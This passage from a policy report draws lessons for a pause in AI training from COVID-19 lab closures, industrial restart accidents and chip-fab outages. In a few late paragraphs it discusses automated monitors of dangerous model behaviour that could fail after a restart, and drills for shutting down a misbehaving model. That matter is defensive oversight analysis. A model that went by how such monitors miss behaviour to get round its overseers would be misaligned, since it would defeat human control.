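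A halt reduces the risk, whatever its size, only if the work does not continue somewhere less careful. No study has examined whether research moved elsewhere after 2014, which is a serious gap because supporters and opponents both rely on guesses about it. The strongest evidence that oversight can reduce the danger without stopping the research comes from only three projects, which HHS reviewed and changed.

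## Laboratory closures in the COVID-19 pandemic

The government's halts to virus research stopped a few dozen projects at most, too few to measure the effect on science as a whole. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic shut most laboratories in Europe and the United States within weeks. The closures are an unusually large natural experiment, but their effects are hard to isolate because the pandemic also closed schools, made people ill and gave scientists an urgent new subject to study.

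### What closed and what stayed open

By mid-April 2020, 91% of American and European scientists in one large survey said their institution had closed to non-essential staff. Paez and Jarvis, in *Redefining Productivity in the Age of COVID-19*, describe mourning the closure of their laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York that March. Research on the coronavirus continued. Most clinical studies stopped, except those evaluating life-saving medicines, according to *The pandemic's unseen wounds*. Anyone who needed only a computer could keep working from home.

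Nobody seems to have measured how long the average laboratory stayed closed. Many institutions closed for months and reopened in stages. A medical campus in Colorado was restarting its research by July 2020, and American universities brought students back that autumn, but the United States kept its travel ban until November 2021. Work at remote sites was delayed longest. Antarctic field operations were often postponed by at least a year or two, and national programmes cancelled some projects, as *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* records.

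### Output rose before it fell

Scientists surveyed in April 2020 expected to publish about 13% less over 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Studies with several more years of data show that output rose at first and fell later, after most laboratories had reopened.

The clearest evidence comes from *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity* (Meirmans, Postma and colleagues, 2025), which uses confidential records of 233,289 manuscripts submitted to 25 journals in ecology and evolution, mostly between 2012 and mid-2023. These fields produced little research on COVID-19, so a rush of papers about the virus could not hide a loss elsewhere. Because there was no unaffected group for comparison, the researchers extended the trend from before March 2020 and measured how far submissions departed from it. Submissions jumped by 11% at the onset of the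 pandemic, then fell by about 12% a year relative to the earlier trend.

After three years, by that estimate, journals were receiving about 0.76 of the manuscripts otherwise expected (1.11 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88), a shortfall of about a quarter. The early surplus lasted about ten months, and the later deficit did not cancel it until late 2021. Anyone who added up the submissions before then would have concluded that closing the laboratories had not reduced ecology's output. The true shortfall is probably somewhat smaller, because growth was already slowing before 2020 and a straight-line trend does not account for that. Some of it may also have other causes, such as the money universities in Britain and Australia lost during the pandemic.

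Other fields followed a similar path. Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado (2025), in *The long shadow of COVID-19*, examined 14 productive countries and found that output peaked in 2021 and then declined for two years in most Western countries, as well as in Japan and Brazil. The decline remained when they left out the life sciences. China and India kept growing, which helps to explain why the worldwide total levelled off rather than fell. Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, counted English-language articles in a database of 17 million papers:

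| Journal articles (millions) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about COVID-19 | 3.64 | 3.90 | 4.09 | 4.10 |
| Growth on the year before | – | 7.2% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| About COVID-19 | – | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Radboud University's *COVID-19 hit Dutch scientists hard, but did not widen the gender gap* describes a recent study with a different result. Three Radboud sociologists tracked more than 8,000 scientists at Dutch universities and found that these scientists published about a third less in 2020 and 2021 than in other years. The results may differ partly because this study followed the same people, whereas a journal's total can rise when new authors join. But many papers published in 2020 were finished before the closures, so it is hard to attribute such a large, early drop to closed laboratories.

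### Where the extra papers came from

With laboratories closed, the extra manuscripts must have come mostly from work that scientists had already done. Casadevall and Clark (2024), in *Estimating the productivity cost of administrative duties and work-related engagements*, looked at submissions to *mBio*, a microbiology journal that publishes mainly experiments. The journal received 1,440 manuscripts in the six months before March 2020 and 1,777 in the next six, a rise of 23.4%. Without the 152 manuscripts about the new virus, the rise was 12.8%. They argue that scientists freed from commuting, conferences and committee meetings wrote up a backlog of results, which they estimate at 20–25% of a typical laboratory's yearly output.

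That figure looks too high. The journal's 337 extra manuscripts amount to about 12% of a normal year's submissions, or 6% without the coronavirus papers, and some of the extras were short reviews that needed no new data. The explanation is still convincing. In an April 2020 survey of more than 800 life scientists, which Meirmans and colleagues summarise, 45% said they were spending more time writing papers and 43% more time analysing data. An ecologist in another survey predicted "a huge gap in 2022 publications" once the old data ran out.

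### Lost hours and missing projects

The survey behind the 13% forecast is the best early measure of how the closures affected working time. For *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020), Myers, Tham and colleagues emailed 400,000 randomly chosen researchers in the United States and Europe on 13 April 2020, all of whom had recently published papers. Within a week, 4,535 heads of research groups and other faculty had answered in full. Their total working time had fallen from 61.4 hours a week to 54.4, and their research time by 24%. About one in 90 of the people emailed gave a usable answer, and scientists whose work had changed most may have been more likely to reply.

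Researchers with a child under five lost a further 16% or so of their research time, a larger difference than for any other personal characteristic. Women lost about 4% more than men in otherwise similar positions. Laboratory closures therefore don't account for the whole decline. Much of it came from closed schools and nurseries, which would stay open during an AI pause.

Myers and colleagues also asked each respondent to forecast their publications assuming the pandemic would last between one and eight more months, with the number chosen at random. Each extra month lowered the forecast by only about 0.6%, so going from one month to eight would lower it by about 4%, about a third of the average expected loss of 13%. Scientists apparently expected even a short interruption to do most of the damage, much as short gaps in grant funding drove out about as many staff as long ones. Or they may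 have ignored the assigned durations and answered from their own beliefs about how long the pandemic would last.

The same team repeated the survey in January 2021, and Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, compared the results. Working time had mostly recovered and was only 2.2 hours a week below its old level. But 27% of scientists had started no new research projects in 2020, compared with 9% in 2019. Among the roughly two-thirds who had done no research on COVID-19, the loss was larger the earlier the stage of work:

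| Change from before the pandemic, scientists not working on COVID-19 | |
|---|---|
| Total working time | −5% |
| New publications | −9% |
| New manuscripts submitted | −15% |
| New projects started | −36% |

The last figure amounts to about one of the three or so projects that each scientist would start in a normal year. Gao and colleagues also examined publication records. On papers unrelated to COVID-19, the proportion of co-author pairs working together for the first time fell by about 5%, and by more in the second half of 2020. Respondents may have understood "new project" in different ways, so the survey's exact numbers are less reliable than their order.

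The ordering explains why publication counts were so misleading. Suppose a laboratory starts three projects a year, and each takes two years to become a paper. In the year of the closure it starts only two, but its staff also write up an old experiment from home. It publishes four papers that year, three the next and two the year after, when everyone is back at work. A critic of the closure would find no harm in the first year's count, and might blame the third year's drop on something else.

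The effects of an AI pause would be similarly delayed. Companies could keep releasing models they had trained before it began, so counting new releases in the first few months would make the pause look harmless or useless. The number of large training runs started would be a better early measure, as the number of new projects was in 2020. The full loss of models, and any catch-up, might not be visible until well after the restart.

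### Work that could go home

In April 2020, scientists in biochemistry, biology, chemistry and chemical engineering reported losing 30–40% of their research time. Those in mathematics, statistics, computer science and economics reported the smallest losses, as little as a quarter of the largest. American doctoral graduates reported a similar pattern a year later, according to *Special focus*, a report by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal agency that surveys them. Biologists and physical scientists reported more disruption than most, and graduates in mathematics and computer science reported the least.

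Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, including many AI researchers, post their papers on arXiv before journal review. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on academic productivity* (2021) found no significant change in the number of papers posted there each month after the pandemic began. This result could partly reflect the same backlog of finished work, but together with the surveys it suggests that closing buildings did little to stop research that people could do on a laptop.

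The closures therefore mostly stopped work that had to be done in a particular room. AI researchers rarely need to be near their machines, since they can send jobs to a data centre from home. Closing an AI company's offices would not pause its training runs, and a rule meant to pause them would have to cover the data centres. These surveys covered universities and nonprofit institutes, so they are only indirect evidence about companies.

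The decline in new projects did not follow this pattern. Gao and colleagues found that it was about the same in every field, and biochemists, who were among those who lost the most time at first, reported a smaller drop than average. Laboratory closures were therefore not the main reason people started less new work. The cause may have been the loss of chance conversations and new collaborators, heavier teaching, or exhaustion, but the surveys cannot separate these. An AI pause might well avoid this decline if researchers stayed at their desks and met each other as usual.

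### The move into COVID-19 research

Research on COVID-19 boomed while most projects stopped. About a third of the scientists Gao and colleagues surveyed worked on COVID-19 in 2020, and they started almost as many projects as before. The pandemic shifted effort between topics far beyond virology. *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* counted nearly two million authors with publications related to COVID-19. These publications peaked at 4.7% of all indexed publications in September 2021.

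Many newcomers came from fields that did not need laboratories. Authors posted 864 pandemic papers in arXiv's quantitative biology section in 2020, compared with 39 in the previous ten years. In 234 of them, none of the authors had posted in that section before. These papers tended to model the outbreak from public data, which required little specialist knowledge of biology.

Subjects other than COVID-19 probably lost some research effort, though estimates of the loss depend on the period studied. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (2021) sorted life-science papers into about 19,000 areas and used difference-in-differences to compare those close to COVID-19 with those far from it. Total output in the distant areas dipped in May 2020 and then returned to its earlier level. This recovery is not very reassuring, because the papers that appeared in 2020 came mostly from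 older projects. Whitaker and colleagues assembled a longer record, which shows that growth outside COVID-19 had almost stopped by 2022.

The shift has partly reversed. COVID-19's share of publications had fallen to 1.9% by July 2024, which is still large for a disease unknown five years earlier. Closed laboratories, the urgency of the disease and the new grants for studying it probably all contributed to the original shift, but it is hard to say how much each mattered. The exemption probably helped too, since it gave biologists who wanted to return to the lab a good reason to choose the one subject allowed. If governments halted large AI training runs but exempted and funded safety research, they might similarly draw people into it. Without the funding, displaced researchers would be as likely to work on better algorithms.

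### Careers, training and abandoned projects

Reports of disruption among new American PhDs rose for years after the closures ended. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *COVID-19 pandemic impacts on doctorate recipients*, 48% of 2021 graduates said the pandemic had disrupted their research, as did 67% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share whose degree took longer rose from 39% to 54%. Students who were nearly finished in March 2020 could write up at home, while those just starting lost the experiments their theses depended on.

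Most of the delayed students seem to have finished eventually. American universities awarded about 52,000 doctorates in 2021, over 57,000 in 2022 and 58,131 in 2024. In each year from 2021 to 2023 about 24% of graduates said the pandemic had changed their long-term career plans, although nearly half of those affected in 2023 said it had opened new opportunities. These surveys leave out anyone who quit before graduating.

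The evidence on postdocs is thinner. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites a July 2020 survey in which nearly two-thirds of respondents said their career prospects had worsened that year, and a later study that found about 41% of postdocs leave academia. That study did not measure how many left because of the pandemic. There seem to be no data on the closures comparable to the tax records used in the research on late grants, so the closures' lasting effect on who stayed in science is uncertain.

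No one has counted abandoned projects across science. The best figure covers a small speciality, doctors with NIH grants who care for newborn babies. *NIH-funded neonatologist physician-scientists* reports that 63% of these doctors said their laboratories had shut temporarily. Among those who had trained at medical schools abroad, 38% had been unable to complete a project, compared with 7% of the others.

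Some of the loss was in skills. One scientist told Global Health NOW's *How COVID Slowed Basic Science* (2022) that he worried about running a laboratory with students who had never had a chance "to run a pipette or a computer algorithm". In Antarctica, experienced staff retired while younger researchers could not get to the ice to learn from them. These are reasons to expect safety to decline somewhat, but the surveys of hours and projects did not measure safety, and any claim about the accidents that followed reopening needs separate evidence. A researcher at the Colorado campus, quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020*, called the closure "a quick freeze and a slow thaw", and thought that returning to full speed was in some ways harder than shutting down.

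## Accidents and errors when stopped operations restart

Industries where one accident can kill many people keep better accident records than research laboratories do. Among them, chemical plants and airlines stopped and restarted on a large scale during the pandemic, and Japan's nuclear reactors did so after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

A stopped operation can become less safe because skills go unused, equipment is neglected, experienced staff leave or the restart is rushed. These four causes need different remedies, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

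### The styrene release at Visakhapatnam

LG Polymers, a subsidiary of the South Korean company LG Chem, made plastics in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. It shut its factory on the night of 24 March 2020 because of the national lockdown, leaving about 1,900 tonnes of liquid styrene, the raw material for polystyrene, in a tank. Factories could reopen from 4 May, and the company planned to restart on 7 May. At about 2:40 that morning, styrene vapour began pouring from the tank and spread over nearby villages. Twelve people died and 585 went to hospital.

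Styrene molecules slowly link together into a polymer. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, and above 65°C it runs out of control. To prevent this, operators keep the liquid cool and well mixed and add a chemical inhibitor. The state government's High-Power Committee (2020) found that LG Polymers did none of these adequately. It ran the refrigeration only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. A change to the pipes in late 2019 had disrupted the mixing, so warm liquid collected at the top. The only temperature sensor was near the bottom and read 17.4°C on the evening before the accident. The committee estimated that the upper layers were above 35°C. The factory had no inhibitor in stock, and the lockdown delayed its April orders.

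There was also a clear warning. Staff went on measuring how much polymer had formed near the bottom of the tank:

| 2020 | 24 March | 10 April | 21 April | 28 April | 2 May | 5 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer (parts per million) | 16 | 40 | 42 | 320 | 437 | 413 |

Managers treated these readings as a product quality issue. They told the committee that their limit was 1,000 parts per million, then changed the figure to 500 in writing. The committee found no industry guideline supporting either number and suggested a limit of about 50.

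The company blamed the long storage during the lockdown, but the committee blamed the company, and most of the faults were indeed older than the lockdown. The tank was about 50 years old, had originally held molasses, and was last cleaned in 2015. Associated Press' *Vizag gas leak* (2020) reports that a second official inquiry also blamed a lack of basic safety norms. The two explanations are compatible. The factory normally used up its styrene quickly, so the badly designed tank did little harm. During the halt the styrene stayed in the tank for longer, but managers kept to their normal procedures.

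Other tanks went through the same halt, but only M6 leaked, so the lockdown alone cannot explain the accident. LG Polymers had about 10,000 tonnes of styrene in two unrefrigerated tanks at the port and almost 3,000 tonnes in a newer tank at the factory. The company had sent inhibitor for the port tanks two days before the lockdown, and the port operator mixed their contents every day.

The authorities also played some part. They refused to let the factory run at a reduced level because it was not on the list of essential industries, and they issued passes for 45 maintenance staff when the company had asked for 60. The committee thought the company should have pressed its case with more senior officials. Still, the rules sorted factories by how much the public needed their products, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a factory is when idle.

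### The danger of starting up

M6 overheated while the factory was still idle, but starting up is also dangerous, even at a well-kept plant. Operators have to carry out many steps they rarely perform, and a mistake in one can cause problems in another. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that process accidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation.

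That figure comes from a 1995 handbook that relied on a 1992 review of large property losses. The figure includes routine start-ups, so it measures the danger of restarting rather than any loss of safety during a halt. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) makes a similar point but relies on the CSB for it, so it adds little independent support.

Two of the CSB's cases involve longer stops. In 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical in Mississippi, injuring three people. Workers thought they had isolated the column five weeks earlier, but steam leaking through valves had been heating the chemical left inside. In 2008, an explosion killed two people at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia when the company restarted a pesticide unit after a long outage to install a new control system. The company had not tested the equipment properly or trained its operators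 well enough on the new controls. The first accident involved neglected equipment, but the second is a greater problem for anyone who hopes to use a halt for improvements, because the improvement itself created a new hazard.

The standard precaution is a pre-start-up safety review, in which staff check what has changed before restarting. In May 2020 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) urged companies to carry one out, noting that whole plants rarely shut for weeks at a time. LG Polymers did not do one, though by May it would also have needed to act on its polymer readings.

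### Blocked probes and unstable landings

The best data on neglected equipment come from aircraft. Airliners measure their speed through small tubes on the nose called pitot probes, where insects sometimes nest. Airbus' *Preparing for a Safe Return to the Skies* counted 15 cases between March and June 2020 in which crews abandoned a take-off or turned back because of unreliable speed readings. Eleven happened on the first flight after the aircraft had been parked, and all 15 flights ended safely. Airbus had previously received about one report of a blocked probe a month, so the rate rose to about four a month even though far fewer aircraft were flying.

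In August 2020 Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published *Pitot-Static Issues After Storage due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which warned of an "alarming trend" in such problems. It said that the risk rose when airlines skipped steps in the storage procedures, although some probes had become blocked even with their covers on. By March 2021 Airbus had received more than 50 reports. EASA's update, *Contamination of Air Data Systems During Aircraft Parking and / or Storage* (2021), added that probes could become blocked within 12 hours on the ground. Long storage was therefore only part of the problem, since airlines often leave the covers off during short stops.

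The evidence on pilots' skills is much less clear. An approach is unstable when the aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) collects flight data from its member airlines. According to FlightGlobal, IATA's figures stayed at about 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights through 2018, 2019 and early 2020, then rose to 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May.

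The jump in unstable approaches probably owes more to changes in routes and types of flight than to pilots' lack of practice, although the figures can't separate these causes. IATA did not offer an explanation, but most pilots had been flying normally until March, so few had had long to lose their skills. An airline that analysed its own safety reports for IATA's *SIRM Special COVID-19 Bulletin, Ed. 2* (2021) noticed that aircraft were taking shorter routes to the runway because the skies were nearly empty, which left pilots less distance in which to slow down and descend. This fits IATA's finding that the unstable approaches mostly involved high speed and low engine thrust. The mix of flights had also changed, with more cargo and repatriation trips to unfamiliar airports.

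Accident rates also don't show clearly whether pilots lost skill during long breaks from flying. IATA (2021) counted 38 accidents in 2020, down from 52 in 2019, but the number of flights fell by 53% to 22 million. The rate was 1.71 accidents per million flights, compared with a five-year average of 1.38. At the average rate, 22 million flights would have had about 30 accidents (22 × 1.38), and chance alone often moves a count of that size by five or six. The extra eight accidents could therefore reflect lost skill or just chance. IATA later put the 2020 rate at 1.58, and the rate fell to 1.01 in 2021, according to IATA's *2021 Safety Data and Emerging and Evolving Safety Risks* (2022). If pilots had lost much skill, the rate should have been higher in 2021 than in 2020, because many more pilots were returning after long breaks.

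### Operators who had never run a reactor

Japan's nuclear halt lasted long enough for the industry to lose much of its experienced workforce. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the country closed all 54 of its reactors after the Fukushima accident and had restarted only 15 by June 2026. The fifteenth, unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, had been offline since March 2012. It belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO said that about 60% of the people due to operate units 6 and 7 had never run a reactor.

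TEPCO delayed the January 2026 restart by a day to correct a wrongly set protective function. During a test, operators had withdrawn one control rod, which regulates the nuclear reaction, and the alarm that should have sounded when they selected a second did not. Within hours of the restart, the company was preparing to shut the reactor down again (PINA's *Nuclear reactor owned by Fukushima plant operator TEPCO to shut down again* (2026)). The unit began sending out power on 16 February and returned to commercial operation on 16 April, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association.

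The alarm fault was a wrong setting, which is hard to blame on inexperienced operators, and the test caught it before the reactor was running. So the episode is weak evidence that losing experienced staff made the plant dangerous. The effects of inexperience on safety would show up in a real emergency, and the unit has had less than a year of operation in which one could occur.

Tohoku Electric faced the same problem when it restarted its Onagawa reactor in 2024. It trained new operators on simulators, sent them to work at thermal power stations and paired them with veterans. The company still called on-the-job experience "incredibly important", because workers need to know how a running reactor behaves to notice when something is wrong (Energy Connects' *Japan's Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers*). Toshiba, which helped to build the plant, has been sending staff there to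 learn. Inexperienced operators from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa also trained at other reactors that had already restarted. Later plants could train their operators this way because Japan restarted its reactors a few at a time rather than all together.

The other industries also lost experienced people, but it is harder to attribute those losses to a halt. At LG Polymers, many engineers with 20 or 30 years' experience had retired or found better jobs, apparently over several years. Airlines lost thousands of staff to early retirement and voluntary redundancy. Their losses are closer to what Tham and colleagues found when research grants lapsed.

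### Pressure to make up lost time

Haste has the weakest evidence of the four mechanisms, partly because few people admit to it. One contributor to IATA's 2021 bulletin noticed airline staff rushing safety checks or allowing less time for them, but gave no figures. LG Polymers planned to restart only three days after the lockdown ended, but the polymer readings had been climbing for weeks, so haste in May cannot have been the main cause of the accident.

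Japan had strong reasons to hurry. TEPCO needs the income to compensate victims of Fukushima, and the central government asked the governor of Niigata, the plant's prefecture, to approve the restart. The regulator has let unit 6 run until September 2029 without the anti-terrorism measures it will eventually require. Another utility, Chubu Electric, manipulated the earthquake data it used to justify safety standards at its Hamaoka plant, and the regulator cancelled its review of the plant. Nuclear Engineering International does not give Chubu's motive, but the data were part of an application to restart. As with the W47 warhead in 1960, a deadline or a commercial need can cause problems that people then attribute to the halt.

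### When a halt improves safety

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is also the best example of a halt that people used well. TEPCO added filtered vents, equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions and stronger protection against earthquakes, and some of these additions address exactly what went wrong at Fukushima. By December 2023 the plant had held 163 general emergency exercises since the accident, according to TEPCO's *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure how well people performed in the exercises.

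TEPCO had to do much of this work. It applied for approval in 2013, and the regulator did not clear the two units until 2017, after which security breaches and unfinished upgrades delayed them for several more years. The breaches show that discipline can lapse even under close supervision. But the condition on restarting gave the company a reason to spend money on a plant that was earning nothing. LG Polymers needed only the lockdown to end before it could restart. The rules for restarting seem to have mattered more than the length of the halt, which strengthens Carlsmith's complaint that plans for an AI pause neglect the restart. The rules also had a serious drawback, since after 15 years most of Japan's reactors were still out of use or had closed for good.

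The airline that noticed the shorter routes found little sign of lost skill overall. About 1% of its medium- and high-risk safety reports from 2020 mentioned errors caused by a lack of recent flying or other effects of the pandemic. Flight data showed no trend, and pilots' training grades did not change significantly. Procedural errors rose, though from a low level. This is one unnamed airline's study of itself, and another article in the same bulletin said crews had been reporting fewer safety problems, which would make the 1% too low. The flight data and training grades are better evidence because they don't depend on crews' willingness to report.

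The airline also found that people tend to forget procedures, such as working through a checklist for a rare fault, sooner than physical skills such as basic flying. It recommended that training concentrate on procedures and emergencies. This training is fairly cheap during a halt if the staff are still there and somebody is paying for the simulators.

### What carries over to AI

A stored AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same after a year on a disk, and a company can resume training from a saved copy. The risks of restarting come from the systems and people around the model.

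A cargo airline described in IATA's bulletin had used a mathematical model of fatigue for years to check that its crews' schedules were safe. During the pandemic it began sending two crews on many flights to avoid stopovers, and the model started to give illogical results. Eventually planners could not produce some schedules at all. The model had always been wrong about this kind of flying, but nobody had noticed because the airline rarely did it. Safety staff found the problem by comparing the model's scores with crews' own reports of fatigue, which had not risen. Luckily, the error produced false alarms. If the model had underestimated fatigue, the schedules would have gone through and fewer people would have had a reason to check.

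AI developers rely on automated monitors to spot dangerous behaviour in their models, and they tune these monitors to their current models and users. After a pause, a company would probably restart with new chips, new methods and perhaps a more capable model. A monitor that worked before the pause could then miss dangerous behaviour, even if nobody had changed it. The Bayer explosion is a reason to test monitors on the new system before the first large training run, and to train the staff who will use them.

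A pause on training would also leave existing models in use, much as the lockdown left styrene in the tank. Staff would still have to monitor them and take unusual readings seriously. IATA's 2022 paper lists the danger that organisations with fewer staff may be slower to detect cyberattacks, which applies directly to a company guarding valuable model weights. Keeping a full safety team through the pause would address much of this, and regular drills would help with rarely used procedures, such as shutting down a misbehaving model.

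## Outages at chip factories and data centres

A chip factory, or fab, runs day and night, and after an unplanned stop it can take weeks or months to return to full output. Chipmakers have published dated accounts of several such stops, so researchers can measure how long each recovery took and how much of the lost work other factories replaced. Data centres, where AI developers train and run their models, also lose power but can recover much faster.

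### Why a fab restarts slowly

Fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that pass through hundreds of processing steps. This takes about three months, according to the trade site SemiMedia, so a working fab always holds thousands of unfinished wafers. A sudden stop can ruin some of them, and engineers have to inspect the rest. Wafers started on the day the fab reopens take about three months to finish, so shipments recover well after production does.

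The machines are the other problem. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* (King, 2021) reported that plants around Austin had closed. Two belonged to NXP, a large maker of car chips. According to its later account of the restart, NXP normally takes about a week to idle one factory for maintenance and two more weeks to restart it. This time, several hours into 15 February, it learned that it would soon lose electricity, and it then lost most of its gas and water too. About 20 people stayed at each site to monitor the chemical tanks and safety systems.

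The utilities came back in late February, and on 27 February more staff returned to the clean rooms, where filters keep dust off the wafers. They checked the air and the safety systems before powering up just under 1,000 machines in each fab. Each machine then had to pass a test for stray particles as small as a thousandth of the width of a hair. The cold had also burst copper pipes, and workers cut through a roof to replace air-handling units that NXP had expected to last as long as the building. The safety checks were still going on in mid-March, a month after the power cut.

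NXP says it took no shortcuts when it restarted. That is the company's own account, but a chip factory has a commercial reason to restart carefully, because a dirty machine ruins the product. An AI company that restarted with a faulty safety monitor might see nothing wrong with its product.

### The fire at Naka

Renesas, a Japanese company that also supplies carmakers, had a worse shutdown a month later. At 2:47 a.m. on 19 March 2021, a plating machine caught fire in the N3 building of its Naka factory, north of Tokyo. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reported that the fire burned 5% of the clean room on one floor and 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building. The whole building stopped production because wafers move between its two floors, so Renesas could not finish any products on the upper floor, even though it had no fire damage.

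The fire also damaged machines that had not burned. Renesas had counted 23 affected machines by 30 March, according to its *UPDATE 4* (2021), though about three-quarters of the unfinished wafers were usable. Suppliers, builders and machine makers sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help, according to *UPDATE 5* (2021). They cleaned the floors, walls and ceilings and replaced the air filters. The clean room was working again on 9 April, and production restarted on 17 April.

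| 2021 | Days after the fire | N3 production capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 0 | 0% |
| 17 April | 29 | Just under 10% |
| End of May | 73 | 88% |
| 24 June | 97 | 100% |

If capacity rose steadily between these dates, Naka lost about 53 days of full output. It made nothing for 29 days, lost another 22 days' worth over the next 44 days, when it averaged 49% of full output, and lost about one and a half days' worth in the last stretch. More than two-fifths of the lost output came after the restart. Renesas valued a month's output at about 13 billion yen and had finished stock worth 2 billion yen to sell, so the lost sales come to roughly 21 billion yen before counting any replacement production.

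Renesas had aimed for full capacity by the end of May but missed that target by more than three weeks. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) expected shipments to return to their old level around the third week of July, four months after the fire. Daiwa Institute of Research (2021) expected the fire to hold back the recovery of Japanese car production until about then.

Other factories replaced part of N3's output. About two-thirds of its products could technically be made elsewhere, in Renesas's other plants or by outside manufacturers, but in March the whole industry was short of capacity. A month later, Renesas had found more spare capacity than it expected.

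In April, Renesas estimated that it could replace 98% of two months' output of the products that outside manufacturers could make, up from an earlier estimate of 90% (*UPDATE 6*, 2021). In June, it reported that this replacement production was going as planned. Outside manufacturers could not make the remaining third of the range, so customers for those chips had to wait.

Renesas restarted production before it had finished the fire protection it thought the building needed. It fitted carbon dioxide extinguishers and automatic dampers before or soon after the restart, but planned to add smoke and heat sensors only in May and to link them to the extinguishers in June. On 21 April, four days after the restart, a power panel in the basement began to smoke, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 7* (2021), and employees put it out at once. This one small incident doesn't prove that Renesas restarted too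 hastily.

### Power cuts and earthquakes

Samsung's fab in Austin stopped in the same storm as NXP's. The market research firm TrendForce thought at first that Samsung's slow, orderly shutdown had damaged no wafers, according to the trade publication DCD. Samsung later said that about 71,000 wafers were affected and that it lost 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million). That is $3,800 to $5,100 a wafer. The fab took over a month to return to full capacity.

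A Samsung executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* said that a warning had given the company time to prepare, and that it had recovered sooner than it expected. Naka had no warning and took about three times as long to recover. The lack of warning doesn't explain the whole difference, since the fire at Naka also destroyed machines.

TrendForce expected the Austin shutdown to cut the world's 12-inch wafer capacity at foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, by 1–2%, according to Evertiq's *Texas winter to impair global 12-Inch wafer foundry capacity*. Even this small loss mattered because customers were already short of chips and other fabs had little spare capacity.

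Earthquakes cause similar damage. One in southern Japan in January 2022 broke quartz parts in the furnaces of a Toshiba group chip factory at Oita. Toshiba expected full production by the end of the second week of March, about seven weeks after the earthquake (*Impact of Earthquakes in the Kyushu Area*, 2022).

None of these stops is known to have delayed a new generation of chips, but they were poor tests of whether a stop could do so. Samsung's Austin fab mostly made 14- and 11-nanometre chips, which were no longer the newest, and the company developed its most advanced processes in South Korea.

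Taiwan is a better test, because TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, develops its new processes there. The earthquake of September 1999 cut power to the chip factories at Hsinchu, which took days to weeks to recover. After the earthquake of April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70% of its machines had recovered within ten hours. It had to scrap some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production that quarter. Its next-generation 2-nanometre process went into volume production in late 2025, as the company had planned before the earthquake. The earthquake delayed shipments but apparently not development, though a stop of a few days is weak evidence of what a year-long stop would do.

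### Forgetting how to build an aeroplane

Fabs usually reopen with the same staff after an outage, but a company whose output falls for longer may lose some of its skill at making the product, which economists call organisational forgetting. The best-known estimate comes from Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose production fell sharply in the mid-1970s and later rose again. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, modelled experience as a stock that grows with each aircraft built, and estimated that about 4% of it was lost each month. At that rate, about 61% of existing experience would remain after a year (0.96^12).

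Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per aircraft by 20%. A three-month halt would leave 88% of the experience and raise the labour per aircraft by about 4%. A year's halt would raise it by about 17%.

Others think the effect is much smaller. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. They studied costs around strikes there and at Lockheed. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors had worked on production lines during the strikes, which kept some knowledge in use.

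They also built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded aircraft, which airlines sometimes wanted to repair with parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without giving forgetting a large role. They had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011 and used a substitute measure, so that result is less certain.

The strikes are weak evidence about long halts, since most strikers return to the same jobs. But the parts shortages matter even if nobody forgets anything, because a manufacturer's suppliers may have shrunk by the time it restarts after a long stop, raising its costs until they recover. An AI company that kept its training team working on smaller models would resemble the factories during a strike, while one that dismissed the team would be closer to Benkard's case.

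### Power failures at AI data centres

Data centres in Texas kept running through the storm that closed the Austin fabs, according to DCD. Even when a data centre stops, an AI training run usually loses only the work done since its last saved copy, provided the machines are undamaged.

On 3 September 2026 an outage hit the Memphis, Tennessee, computing centre of SpaceXAI, the company Elon Musk founded as xAI. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that some services of the company's chatbot, Grok, were down for about three and a half hours. Claude and ChatGPT had trouble the same morning, but nobody has confirmed a common cause. OpenAI blamed a routing error for part of its disruption. These reports cover services to users and contain no evidence that any company's next model was delayed.

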